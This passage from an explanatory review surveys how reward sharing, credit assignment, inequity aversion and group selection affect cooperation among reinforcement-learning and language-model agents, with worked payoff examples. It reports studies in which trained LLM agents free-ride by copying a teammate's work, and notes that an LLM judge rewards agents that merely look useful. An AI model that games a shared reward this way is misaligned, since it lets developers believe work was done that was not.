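Reputation came last among the mechanisms. Adding the information needed to tell justified from unjustified defection made it worse, though in theory this fuller version can support cooperation just as the other mechanisms can. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They mentioned uncertainty about what others intended or would do in 58 per cent of their explanations for their choices under reputation.

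Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the agents may have struggled because they saw raw histories and had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting them. This is plausible because gossip succeeded in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, though the two studies also used different games, models and time horizons. Tewolde stresses that the ranking applies to these particular implementations.

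Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often, became less common as models that exploited it spread, and the average payoff fell. With repetition, mediators or contracts, models that handled the mechanism well earned more and came to dominate the population, and cooperation became nearly universal. They could not run this simulation for reputation, because partners changed every round and the results could not be reduced to payoffs for each pairing of models.

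This tests play and selection, not gradient training. The simulation only changed how common each of the six models was, so it could not produce a strategy that none of them already used. Gradient training could produce a new strategy, such as a way to profit from a badly written contract. With the simple contract above, however, the payment of 2 changes a naive learner's gradient from −1 to +1, so training would favour cooperation for as long as someone enforces the contract.

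## Shared rewards: when agents are paid for each other's results

Repetition, opponent shaping and reputation work by making an agent's own payoff depend on how others react, but they leave its reward equal to that payoff. A developer can also change the reward itself, so that an agent is rewarded partly for benefiting others and cooperation doesn't depend on retaliation or observers.

### How much agents must share

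Suppose two agents in the donation game each keep a share s of their own payoff and pass the remaining 1 − s to the other. An agent that cooperates now bears only sc of the cost and receives (1 − s)b of the benefit to its partner. Cooperation therefore pays when

(1 − s)b > sc, or s < b/(b + c).

In the running example the limit is 3/4, so each agent must give away more than a quarter of its reward. With s = 0.7, the gradient is 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 instead of −1. The transfers cancel when both cooperate, so each agent still gets 2. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls this limit the game's self-interest level and derives the same 3/4 for a prisoner's dilemma with these values.

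The condition does not depend on the partner's behaviour, so cooperating is better in every situation and passes Geng and colleagues' stability test at any discount factor. Cooperation holds even when agents know which round is last, because they have no reason to defect in that round either.

Agents in larger groups have to share more of their rewards. Suppose cooperating still costs c = 1 and creates a total benefit of b = 3, but the benefit is now split evenly among the other n − 1 agents, and each agent splits the reward it gives away evenly among the others. The limit on the fraction of its own reward an agent can keep becomes b/(b + c(n − 1)), which is 3/5 for three agents, 1/4 for ten and about 0.03 for a hundred.

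Agents can keep much more of their rewards if they share only with the agents whose actions affect them. In a ring where each agent benefits from one particular neighbour's cooperation, giving that neighbour a quarter of its reward is enough at any group size. Willis and colleagues also analyse a ring where every agent affects every other, with the effect halving at each step of distance. In that ring, agents that share only with their two nearest neighbours can keep at least 3/7 of their rewards, regardless of the ring's size.

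In a public goods game with equal sharing, the condition is s < r/n. In the three-player game described earlier, r = 1.5, so the condition holds if each player keeps less than half of its own reward.

### Is full sharing best?

If each of n agents keeps only 1/n of its reward and shares the rest equally, all receive the team average, and no agent can gain by lowering the team's total reward. In several experiments, teams did at least as well when agents kept more than 1/n, although one would expect equal sharing to work best.

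In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained seven agents with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, on two games, Commons Harvest and Clean Up. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. The researchers first trained the agents without sharing, adding them one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four preserved the apples, while groups of five or more stripped the patches bare. Starting from these selfish policies, the researchers then lowered the share s in steps. The table shows the group's average total reward near the point where cooperation returned.

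| Share kept | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commons Harvest** | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 | |
| **Clean Up** | | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 | 4,313 |

Under full sharing, each agent would keep 0.14 of its own reward. The best results came when agents kept 0.29 and 0.25, so that each valued its own apple 2.5 times and twice as much as another agent's, respectively. These shares again beat full sharing when Willis and colleagues trained new groups, starting from agents that had only played alone. But with five runs per setting, the differences that appear as sharing increases past the best share are within the noise, so the results are stronger evidence that partial sharing is enough than that full sharing does harm.

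*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) uses "credo" to mean how much weight an agent puts on its own reward, its team's and the whole group's. In a version of Clean Up with six agents, those that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the group's earned 33 per cent more than those with fully shared rewards. Under full sharing, typically four agents cleaned and two picked apples. Adding some weight on their own reward led two of the cleaners to pick apples instead, and the remaining two were enough to do the cleaning. Agents that shared rewards only within teams of two also earned at least 30 per cent more than those with full sharing.

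*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) suggests that teammates at first help an agent discover valuable behaviour, but as the team grows, the agent has more difficulty identifying what its own actions contributed.

### The price of sharing

A simple calculation shows how fast this difficulty grows. Take a public goods game in which n agents each contribute with probability p, independently of one another, and all receive the team's average reward. One contribution costs 1 and returns r to the group, so it raises the average by (r − 1)/n. The choices of the other n − 1 agents move the same average up and down, with a standard deviation of (r − 1)/n × √((n − 1)p(1 − p)). The ratio of an agent's own effect to this noise is

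1/√((n − 1)p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.5, the ratio is 1 for five agents and 0.2 for 101 agents. The factor r cancels, so a more valuable public good doesn't make the signal clearer.

Individual reward, by contrast, gives each agent a clear signal to defect. With 101 agents and r = 3, an agent gains 0.97 by withholding its contribution, while the others' choices move its payoff by only about 0.15. The ratio of the first number to the second is 6.5, more than thirty times as high as under the team average.

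The noise falls as the other agents become more predictable, and at p = 0.99 the ratio for 101 agents returns to about 1. But an agent that contributes 99 per cent of the time has few defections to compare with its contributions, which exactly offsets the benefit of lower noise. So at any p, the number of rounds an agent needs to measure its own effect is proportional to n − 1, and agents in the group of 101 need 25 times as many rounds as agents in the group of five.

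### Lazy agents

A noisy team reward can teach an agent to do nothing. If an agent stands idle while a teammate improves, the team's reward rises and the update reinforces the agent's idleness. Its first clumsy attempts to help may later get in the teammate's way and lower the reward. Researchers call an agent that settles into idleness "lazy."

A lazy agent with a fully shared reward leaves the work to others because it has not learned that it would earn more by contributing. A free-rider in a social dilemma behaves similarly, but gains by doing so. A more accurate measure of the lazy agent's contribution would help it, but retaliation would not.

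One such measure is the difference reward, which gives each agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that agent had done nothing. In the public goods game, the others' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. If the result is the team's total payoff, a contributor always receives r − 1 and a non-contributor receives 0, so the noise disappears. The agent's interests also stay aligned with the team's, because its actions can't change the subtracted term. In more complicated games, the developer has to simulate or estimate the team's result without the agent. When contributions overlap, an agent's added value also depends on which teammates are present. Shapley values deal with this by averaging that added value over all possible subsets of teammates, which takes much more computation.

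Value decomposition learns a separate value estimate for each agent, such that the estimates together predict the team's return, without comparing an agent's action to an imagined alternative. If the estimates simply add up, training gradually credits each agent with the part of the return that varies with its actions. But a sum cannot represent work that succeeds only when agents act together. In Clean Up, pollution falls only when at least two agents clean at once, so the value of one agent's cleaning depends on whether another is cleaning too. A later method, QMIX, combines the estimates through a network and requires only that the team's value never falls when an agent's estimate rises.

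Good credit assignment does not guarantee good results. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used QMIX to train two agents that harvested from one apple tree. The agents moved to areas without apples until the researchers raised the reward for an apple from 1 to 10. Agents that received both their own reward and a common reward for preserving the resource gathered more apples than the QMIX agents, and took the last apple in only 13.2 per cent of episodes. The common reward used features the researchers designed for this game, so the advantage did not come only from mixing the two rewards.

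### Training teams of language models

Developers who train language models to work as a team often start with a fully shared reward. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with MAGRPO, a multi-agent version of GRPO. MAGRPO gives each joint answer to a task one score and uses the same advantage to update every agent.

In one test, two 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen models summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and one in detail. The reward depended on the two summaries' lengths, their shared vocabulary and their use of linking words. The trained pair reached 94.5 per cent of the normalised maximum, compared with 23.2 per cent for an untrained pair working in parallel and 36.7 per cent for a single model. These are crude measures of writing, but a joint reward is a natural choice because the relative length of two summaries depends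 on both.

The credit problem is also mild with two agents. In the public goods calculation, an agent's own effect is twice the noise when n = 2 and p = 0.5. Success with pairs is therefore weak evidence of success with large teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding as a problem that this kind of method does not directly address.

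Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that agents can become lazy even in pairs. In their system, one agent plans and monitors while another carries out the reasoning, and only the final answer earns a reward. After training, the reasoning agent often just summarised or copied the planner's messages. To measure its influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one message at a time and checked how much the next message changed. The reasoning agent had much more influence before training than after. The team's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, also fell slightly after training, from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent.

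Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the update rule, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. With the same positive advantage, each message in a two-turn conversation gets twice the weight of a message in a four-turn one. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so successful ones received extra reinforcement. They also argue that short failures receive a smaller penalty, but their formula makes the penalty per message larger, so the explanation is weaker for failures. Removing the division helped but did not eliminate the laziness. They then added credit for each message's influence on the next, averaged over similar messages, and a reward for discarding misleading earlier work when this helped. With these changes, accuracy reached 78.4 per cent.

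Other recent methods also estimate individual contributions. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) adds Shapley credit to the team's reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys several more, including M-GRPO, which compares results across different team compositions, and LLM-MCA, which has a language model read the whole conversation and judge each agent's part. This judge can recognise a useful objection, but it also rewards agents for only looking useful.

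The benefit of individual credit seems to depend on the task. In *COSAC* (2026), four small Qwen models answered ten science questions in turn. When the team's reward required agreement on the correct answer, individual credit raised the final reward from 0.84 to 0.91. When the reward depended on how many individual answers were correct, the shared-advantage method scored slightly higher, but within the margin of error. Ten questions are too few to confirm this pattern.

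*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) rewards models for their discussion as well as its result. Several models answer separately and then debate, and a verifier scores the outcome. Models earn extra reward for correcting others and persuading them. Training the models together improved their collaboration, while training single models was not enough.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, start from a public goods game. Their method, MAC-SPGG, has language models work on a task one after another, with the last model's output as the team's answer. Each model's reward is

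−own cost + (r/n) × final score − penalty if the final score misses a target + bonus.

The bonus grows with the product of the model's own score and the final score. Liang and colleagues prove that contributing is then the only equilibrium if r/n exceeds the cost of a small improvement in quality and the bonus and penalty are large enough. In an ordinary public goods game, the condition on r/n would make contributing worthwhile even without a bonus, so the proof shows only that agents contribute once the designer has removed the dilemma.

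Three Qwen models, each seeing only the previous model's output, scored 94 per cent on grade-school mathematics with the mechanism and 77 per cent without it. This comparison switches the whole mechanism on or off, so it does not isolate the effect of the bonus. The order of the models had a larger effect. In a team of three different models, accuracy fell from 95 to 66 per cent when the smallest model went last instead of first.

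### Preferences about others' results

A developer can also give agents preferences about how their rewards compare with those of others. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed inequity aversion, based on models of human fairness. An agent's reward falls by α for each point others are ahead of it (envy) and by β for each point it is ahead of them (guilt).

If one agent defects against a cooperator in the running example, their payoffs differ by 4. Guilt reduces the defector's reward to 3 − 4β, which is less than the 2 from cooperating once β exceeds one quarter, the same fraction of reward that agents must give away under sharing. Envy lowers the exploited cooperator's reward from −1 to −1 − 4α. This makes cooperating with a defector even worse, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the coefficients. Strong enough guilt therefore turns the donation game into a Stag Hunt,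 whereas sharing makes cooperation the better choice against a defector too.

Envy is more useful where agents can punish one another, because those who have fallen behind gain by punishing a greedy agent. This may explain why inequity aversion did badly in a comparison in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), which used an iterated prisoner's dilemma without a separate punishing action. Altmann, Phan and colleagues set the envy weight α to 5 and the guilt weight β to 0.05. At their payoffs, β would have had to exceed one third to make a single defection unattractive.

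Researchers need not set such preferences by hand, since an outer search can evolve the reward function according to the group's return.

### Payments and changing reward scales

Agents can reward each other for particular acts instead of committing to a fixed share. In MATE, they exchange tokens of a fixed value, which count as reward. In LIO, each agent learns how much to reward others for their actions. Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, which derives these incentives from differences between the agents' rewards.

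A DRIVE agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. Suppose a defector reports 3 to a victim that averages −1. The reply is −4, so the defector ends up with −1 and the victim with 3. This swaps their payoffs, which has the same effect in the donation game as sharing with s = 0.

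The table compares an agent's reward under several schemes in the running example. Cooperation is the better choice against any partner if the first number exceeds the third and the second exceeds the fourth.

| Scheme | Both cooperate | Cooperates with a defector | Defects against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff only** | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Sharing, s = 0.7** | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
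| **Inequity aversion, α = 1, β = 0.3** | 2 | −5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| **MATE, x = 1.5** | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **MATE, x = 1.5, game payoffs × 10** | 23 | −8.5 | 28.5 | 0 |
| **DRIVE** | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

In the MATE rows, a fixed token of 1.5 is large enough at the original payoffs but has little effect once the payoffs are ten times as large. Sharing and DRIVE do not have this problem because their transfers grow with the payoffs. The sharing limit b/(b + c) depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost.

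Altmann and colleagues tested this in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and a 12-agent apple harvest. They changed the scale of the rewards during training through steady growth, exponential decay, sudden steps or irregular swings. When the scale stayed fixed, MATE and DRIVE both sustained high cooperation in the larger games. When it changed, MATE still worked well only under steady growth in the apple harvest, and it sometimes did worse than naive learning. LIO still worked in the four-agent Coin Game, but its performance deteriorated elsewhere. DRIVE was largely unaffected, apart from brief dips when the swings brought all rewards close to zero.

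All these changes applied equally to every agent. DRIVE compares raw rewards, so if only one agent's rewards had grown tenfold, it could have treated the increase as exploitation. DRIVE also depends on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply can impose an undeserved penalty, and that agents become naive learners again if none of them take part.

### Shared rewards do not teach agents to handle defectors

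Agents trained on a reward that removes the dilemma have no reason to learn a defence against defectors. The training also weakens any reciprocity they already have. Under the summed reward in the running example, an agent that started out retaliating would lose 2 each time and learn to stop. This is how greedy agents came to exploit unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split.

More complex games give similar evidence. In a 2025 study of Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues mixed two groups of agents. One group had learned restraint under shared rewards, and the other had learned to overharvest without them. In every mix, an agent earned more with the overharvesting policy. The restrained agents left apples to regrow but did nothing that made taking those apples unprofitable.

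*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a related failure in populations where all agents have the same reward mixture. Some agents did the work that benefited everyone and kept doing it no matter how radically the rest of the group changed. Populations with varied mixtures learned policies that generalised better, perhaps because their members had trained with partners who cooperated less.

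A smaller amount of sharing might avoid this problem. Cooperating with a partner whose reaction is ρ changes the agent's own payoff by bρ − c, as before, and the partner's by b − cρ. It therefore pays when

s(bρ − c) + (1 − s)(b − cρ) > 0.

If each agent keeps 90 per cent of its own reward in the running example, ρ must exceed about 0.23 for cooperation to increase its reward, compared with one third without sharing. Cooperating with a partner that never reacts still lowers the agent's reward by 0.6, so the agent would learn to cooperate with moderately responsive partners and defect against unresponsive ones. Sharing just below the threshold makes reciprocity easier to learn, and reciprocity is no longer needed once sharing passes the threshold. These are predictions from the formula, and experiments would have to test whether they hold when both agents are learning.

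### When one developer controls every agent

The objection matters less if the agents never meet a defector. Liu and colleagues consider a team of models that write a large program together, and point out that "None of these agents is self-interested". The developer owns all of them and can keep rewarding them for the team's result. The agents then have little need for robustness to exploitation, and the remaining difficulty is giving each one accurate credit.

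This reply holds only while agents deal solely with teammates who share their reward. A company's purchasing agent deals with sellers that work for someone else. Willis and colleagues' transfers could in principle apply here, but both sides would need a common currency and a binding agreement. A developer may also later train one team member on its individual performance, which restores the incentive to defect.

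Agents may also extend the habit of cooperating with teammates to outsiders. In a second experiment in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, 25 deep Q-learners in five teams played a donation game in which cooperating gave the partner b = 5 and took c = 1 from the cooperator. Each agent received its team's reward and could see which team its partner belonged to. Cooperating with an outsider reduced the agent's own team's reward by 1 with no direct return, yet almost all the agents learned to do it. This did no harm in the experiment because the outsiders had undergone the same training and cooperated too. A team with the same habit would lose 1 each time it dealt with an outsider that had learned to defect.

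## Group selection: when whole groups are kept or copied

A developer who trains many agents sets the rewards they learn from and also decides which ones to keep. In population-based training, agents learn side by side, and the system periodically replaces weak ones with slightly altered copies of strong ones. Markets can have a similar effect when users leave one assistant for another that earns more.

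Selection on each agent's own score tends to favour defectors, because a defector earns more than the cooperators in its group. But groups with many cooperators earn more in total than groups with few. Group selection uses this difference between groups by keeping or copying agents, or parts of agents, according to how well their group did.

### When cooperators earn more overall

Cooperators can earn less than defectors in every mixed group and still earn more on average. Suppose eight cooperators and eight defectors play a public goods game in groups of four. Each cooperator contributes 1, which the game doubles and shares equally among the group's four members. The table shows what each player gains or loses compared with a group in which nobody contributes.

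| Group | Each cooperator | Each defector |
|---|---|---|
| **4 cooperators** | 1 | – |
| **3 cooperators, 1 defector** | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **1 cooperator, 3 defectors** | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **4 defectors** | – | 0 |
| **Average over all players** | 0.625 | 0.375 |

In both mixed groups, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator. Cooperators still earn more on average overall, because half of each type play only with their own type. In the two mixed groups alone, cooperators would average 0.25 and defectors 0.75.

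To find the general condition, let n be the group size and k the multiplier, which earlier sections called r. Assortment, F, is how much likelier a cooperator is than a defector to have a cooperator as any given partner. A cooperator pays 1 and gets k/n of it back. It also has, on average, (n − 1)F more cooperating partners than a defector has, and each of them is worth another k/n. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors when

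(k/n)(1 + (n − 1)F) > 1.

In the four groups above, a cooperator's partners cooperate 75 per cent of the time and a defector's partners 25 per cent, so F is 0.5 and the left side is 1.25. In the two mixed groups alone, both figures are 50 per cent, so F is 0 even though one group is more cooperative than the other.

With k = 2, assortment F must exceed 1/3 in groups of 4 and 0.49 in groups of 64. In the donation game the condition becomes bF > c, so the running example also needs F above 1/3. Assortment plays the same role here as the partner's reaction ρ does in repeated play, where ρ must exceed the same threshold.

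The left side of the condition also equals k times the share of all variation in cooperation that lies between groups. With k = 2, more than half the variation must lie between groups to meet the condition. If groups of size n form at random from a large population, the share is 1/n, which is a quarter in groups of 4 and under 2 per cent in groups of 64. Random grouping therefore favours unconditional cooperators only if k exceeds n, in which case there is no dilemma because cooperating is already in each agent's own interest.

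Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, derive an equivalent condition. They argue that altruism always needs such assortment, whatever mechanism produces it. They also note that cooperators do worse when spread evenly across groups than when spread randomly. With exactly one cooperator in every group, every defector has a cooperating partner but no cooperator does, so cooperators lose at any k.

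### Copying whole groups

Groups can produce assortment without anyone choosing partners, as long as they stay together and reproduce as units. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak analysed such a process in 2006. Their population has m groups of at most n members, who play the donation game within their group. Members with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and their offspring join the same group. A group that outgrows n usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and replaces another group. Selection favours cooperation when

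b/c > 1 + n/m.

The condition is equivalent to m(b − c) > nc. A member of an all-cooperator group earns b − c more than a member of an all-defector group, and this advantage matters more when there are more groups. Within a group, a cooperator earns c less than a defector, which matters more when the group is larger. In the running example the condition is n < 2m, so with ten groups cooperation can spread if each has fewer than 20 members.

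The formula assumes that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, that splits are rare and that nobody migrates. When splits are rare, either cooperators or defectors have time to take over a group before it splits, so nearly all the variation lies between groups and F is close to 1. Migration mixes the groups again and raises the required b/c.

The formula also assumes that a splitting group is equally likely to replace any other group. In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen compare this with a ring in which each group can replace only its neighbours. Because neighbours exchange members and descend from one another, a cooperative group mostly competes with other cooperative groups and gains less from cooperating.

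In their model, when competition is global, the required b/c is inversely proportional to 1 + (n − 1)r_s, where r_s measures how alike members of the same group are. When competition is local, this quantity falls by n·r₁, where r₁ measures how alike members of neighbouring groups are. With n = 10, r_s = 0.5 and r₁ = 0.3, the quantity falls from 5.5 to 2.5, which more than doubles the required b/c. Local competition also makes members of the same group more alike, which offsets part of the increase, but with more than three groups, the required b/c is always higher than under global competition. The same problem could arise in a training league that mostly matched a successful team against copies of itself.

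### Selecting a reward function by the group's score

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) brought these ideas into deep reinforcement learning in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They trained 50 agents in groups of five on Cleanup and Harvest, the river-cleaning and apple-picking games described earlier. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions and learned from reward as usual, and a very small reward network. The reward network took in how much each player had recently earned and added a bonus or penalty to the agent's own reward. It changed only through selection and random mutation, not through learning during play.

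In the main experiment, the five players in an episode had different policy networks but shared one reward network. Wang and colleagues selected policy networks by the individual player's return and reward networks by the total return of all five players. They compared this scheme with several controls.

| Reward networks | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (baseline)** | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
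| **None** | Cooperators together | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
| **One per agent, selected on own return** | Random | No better than baseline | Moderately better |
| **One per agent, selected on own return** | Cooperators together | Very high | Very high |
| **Shared, selected on group return** | Random | Very high | Very high |

Assortment explains much of this pattern. When each agent had its own reward network and met random partners, F was close to zero. A network that made its agent clean the river helped four other players and lowered its own score, so selection tended to remove it. When all five players shared one reward network, F was 1 for reward networks, even though policy networks could still meet at random. The condition then becomes k > 1, which holds for any worthwhile public good.

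Matching cooperators with each other was not enough to sustain cooperation in the control without reward networks. In Cleanup, this control grouped agents by how much they had recently cleaned, but cleaning still brought the cleaner no reward. Ordinary learning probably removed the habit faster than selection could preserve it. For cooperation to last, selection had to act on something that also changed the agents' training signal.

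Within an episode, agents respond to one another's earnings, much as they do under the shared rewards of the previous section, but here selection finds the reward function. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' earnings rewarding. In Harvest, selection produced a more complex function, with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to respond to overharvesting.

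Wang and colleagues note that this differs from the usual form of group selection, because policy networks keep switching to different reward networks and no group persists. This makes the method easier to use, since a developer can score one component by its group's results without keeping teams together. But the method requires every player to use the shared component and to see the others' rewards exactly. The experiments did not test these agents against outsiders with selfish reward functions.

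### Why small groups cooperated in a simulated market

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users with AI assistants. Each user had one of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and asked it for either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" strategy. The models had written the strategies in advance and translated them into code.

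In each generation, users played at least four games in randomly drawn groups. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Each user then looked at one random user from the whole population and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more.

The three games were a public goods game with k = 2; a common pool game, in which players harvested a stock that regrew more slowly if they took too much; and a collective risk game, in which everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from the lowest possible group total (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent).

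| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| **Common pool** | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection likely explains why Collective users remained common in small groups in the public goods and common pool games. A group of 4 random users is more likely than a group of 64 to be all Collective, and all-Collective groups do well. The Traulsen–Nowak formula seems consistent with this explanation. With 512 users, the formula implies that cooperation requires a benefit-to-cost ratio above 1.03 in groups of 4 and above 9 in groups of 64. In the public goods game, a contribution gives the other players about three times its net cost in groups of 4 and twice its net cost in groups of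 64, so the formula would predict cooperation only in the small groups.

However, the formula does not apply to this simulation. It describes groups that stay together and reproduce as units, but the simulation's groups dissolved after each game, and users copied individuals from anywhere in the population. Randomly regrouping 512 users makes F about −0.002, while cooperation in the public goods game needs F above 1/3. When 40 per cent of users are Collective, Collective and Selfish users each have about a 6 per cent chance of getting three Collective partners, and a Selfish user can earn more from those partners by defecting.

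The study's robustness checks also count against group selection. Playing more games per generation averages out lucky groupings, which should weaken any group selection that relies on them. But when Willis and colleagues raised the number of games from 4 to 16, the share of Collective users in groups of 4 stayed at 40 per cent in public goods and fell only from 56 to 54 per cent in the common pool.

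They also varied how strongly payoffs influenced copying. With no influence, random mutation would keep the average share of Collective users at one half. In the public goods game with groups of 4, the share fell from 53 to 40 to 18 per cent as the influence grew, so selection was working against the Collective strategies.

Reciprocity within the 20 rounds is a more plausible explanation for the cooperation in small groups. Fletcher and Doebeli's condition counts the cooperative acts that an agent receives, whatever the type of agent they come from. If contributing prompts others to contribute later, a cooperator can therefore receive more help than a defector even in random groups. A contributor loses 1 − k/n on its own contribution and gains k/n from each additional contribution by someone else. It breaks even if it prompts

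n/k − 1

additional contributions over the rest of the game. With k = 2, that is 1 in a group of 4 but 31 in a group of 64.

Many of the strategies could respond in this way. A typical Collective strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. One player often determines whether a group of 4 reaches that threshold, but rarely does in a group of 64.

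In the common pool, a player who overharvests faces a further penalty from damage to the stock, which also shrinks as the group grows. Suppose one player doubles its harvest once while the others keep harvesting with restraint. Under the game's growth rule, smaller later harvests cancel about 35 per cent of that player's gain in a group of 4 but less than 2 per cent in a group of 64. Even in the small group, this loss would not deter overharvesting unless the other players also reacted.

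The share of Collective users is also a poor measure of cooperation. When payoffs influenced copying most strongly, selection left 87 per cent of users in the small common pool groups with Gemini's Selfish strategies, yet the population managed the stock well, with welfare at 94 per cent. These strategies often opened with cooperation and did well among themselves in small groups.

This does not prove that reciprocity made small groups do well, because Willis and colleagues did not remove it. A direct test would show each player the number of cooperators in some other group, so that its actions could not change the number its partners see. If small groups still did well in the public goods game, reciprocity could not be the reason.

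### Repetition combined with group competition

Selection between groups can also preserve reciprocity that would otherwise decay. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) models pairs who take turns giving each other any part of an endowment, with every gift doubled. A strategy is an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift. Within groups of 24, strategies that earn more become more common, and some members migrate each generation.

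With repeated play but no competition between groups, cooperation arose and then collapsed in three steps.

1. Strategies with generous opening gifts that return slightly more than they receive take over. Once everyone gives nearly everything, it hardly matters how a strategy would respond to a small gift, so these responses drift at random.
2. The drift lets in strategies that return more than they receive after small gifts but less after large ones. Efferson and colleagues call this ambiguous reciprocity.
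3. Strategies that always return less than they receive then replace the ambiguous ones, and giving falls to almost nothing.

Extending each relationship from 100 to 1,000 interactions made little or no difference. The collapse resembles the way training erodes tit-for-tat, and it did not happen when Efferson and colleagues restricted the possible strategies to rule out ambiguous reciprocity. Results from two-action games may therefore make reciprocity look more durable than it would be among agents that can choose how much to help.

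When each pair met only once, competition between groups did not reliably sustain cooperation either. It worked only if few members migrated, the richer group almost always won, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until it competed. If members moved away before the groups competed, they took their gains with them, so a cooperative group lost its advantage.

Combining repetition with competition between groups produced high cooperation under a much wider range of conditions. Repetition allows both cooperative and uncooperative reciprocity within a group, and competition between groups favours the cooperative kind because it earns higher payoffs. Differences between groups accounted for only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies. That would be far too little to sustain unconditional cooperation in the public goods game with k = 2, but it was enough to stabilise reciprocity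 that was already advantageous within groups.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same effect in language models. Six copies of a model played prisoner's dilemmas in three kinds of tournament. The table gives the share of cooperative moves.

| | Repetition only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 14B** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
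| **Phi-4 reasoning** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito 14B** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly with teammates. The exception was Cogito, which answered questions about the game less accurately.

The instructions may explain these results without any effect from combining the two mechanisms. Under repetition alone, the prompt told each agent to maximise its own score. Under group competition alone, it told agents to maximise their team's score, but they played only against the other team. Only the combined condition included games between teammates who were both told to maximise their team's score. With the payoffs in the prompt, cooperating with a teammate always raises that score, from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. Matches in all three conditions could also last several rounds, so the comparison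 does not separate repetition from one-shot play. No model's weights changed and no team was copied, so the experiment shows how models respond to team goals but not what group selection would do to them.

### Selection across generations of language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, copied successful agents but selected them individually. In each generation, 12 copies of a model played a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No pair met twice, but donors could see what the recipient had last given, along with up to two earlier donations in the same chain. The six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

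Over ten generations, average resources rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Even with Claude, agents became cooperative in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may fail below some threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish one.

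Selection may not have caused the rise in generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, whereas new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity will increase even if the survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

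*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compared selection by profit with the missing control, random selection. Its 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the simulation replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's. In the neutral control, the simulation removed agents and picked prompts to copy at random.

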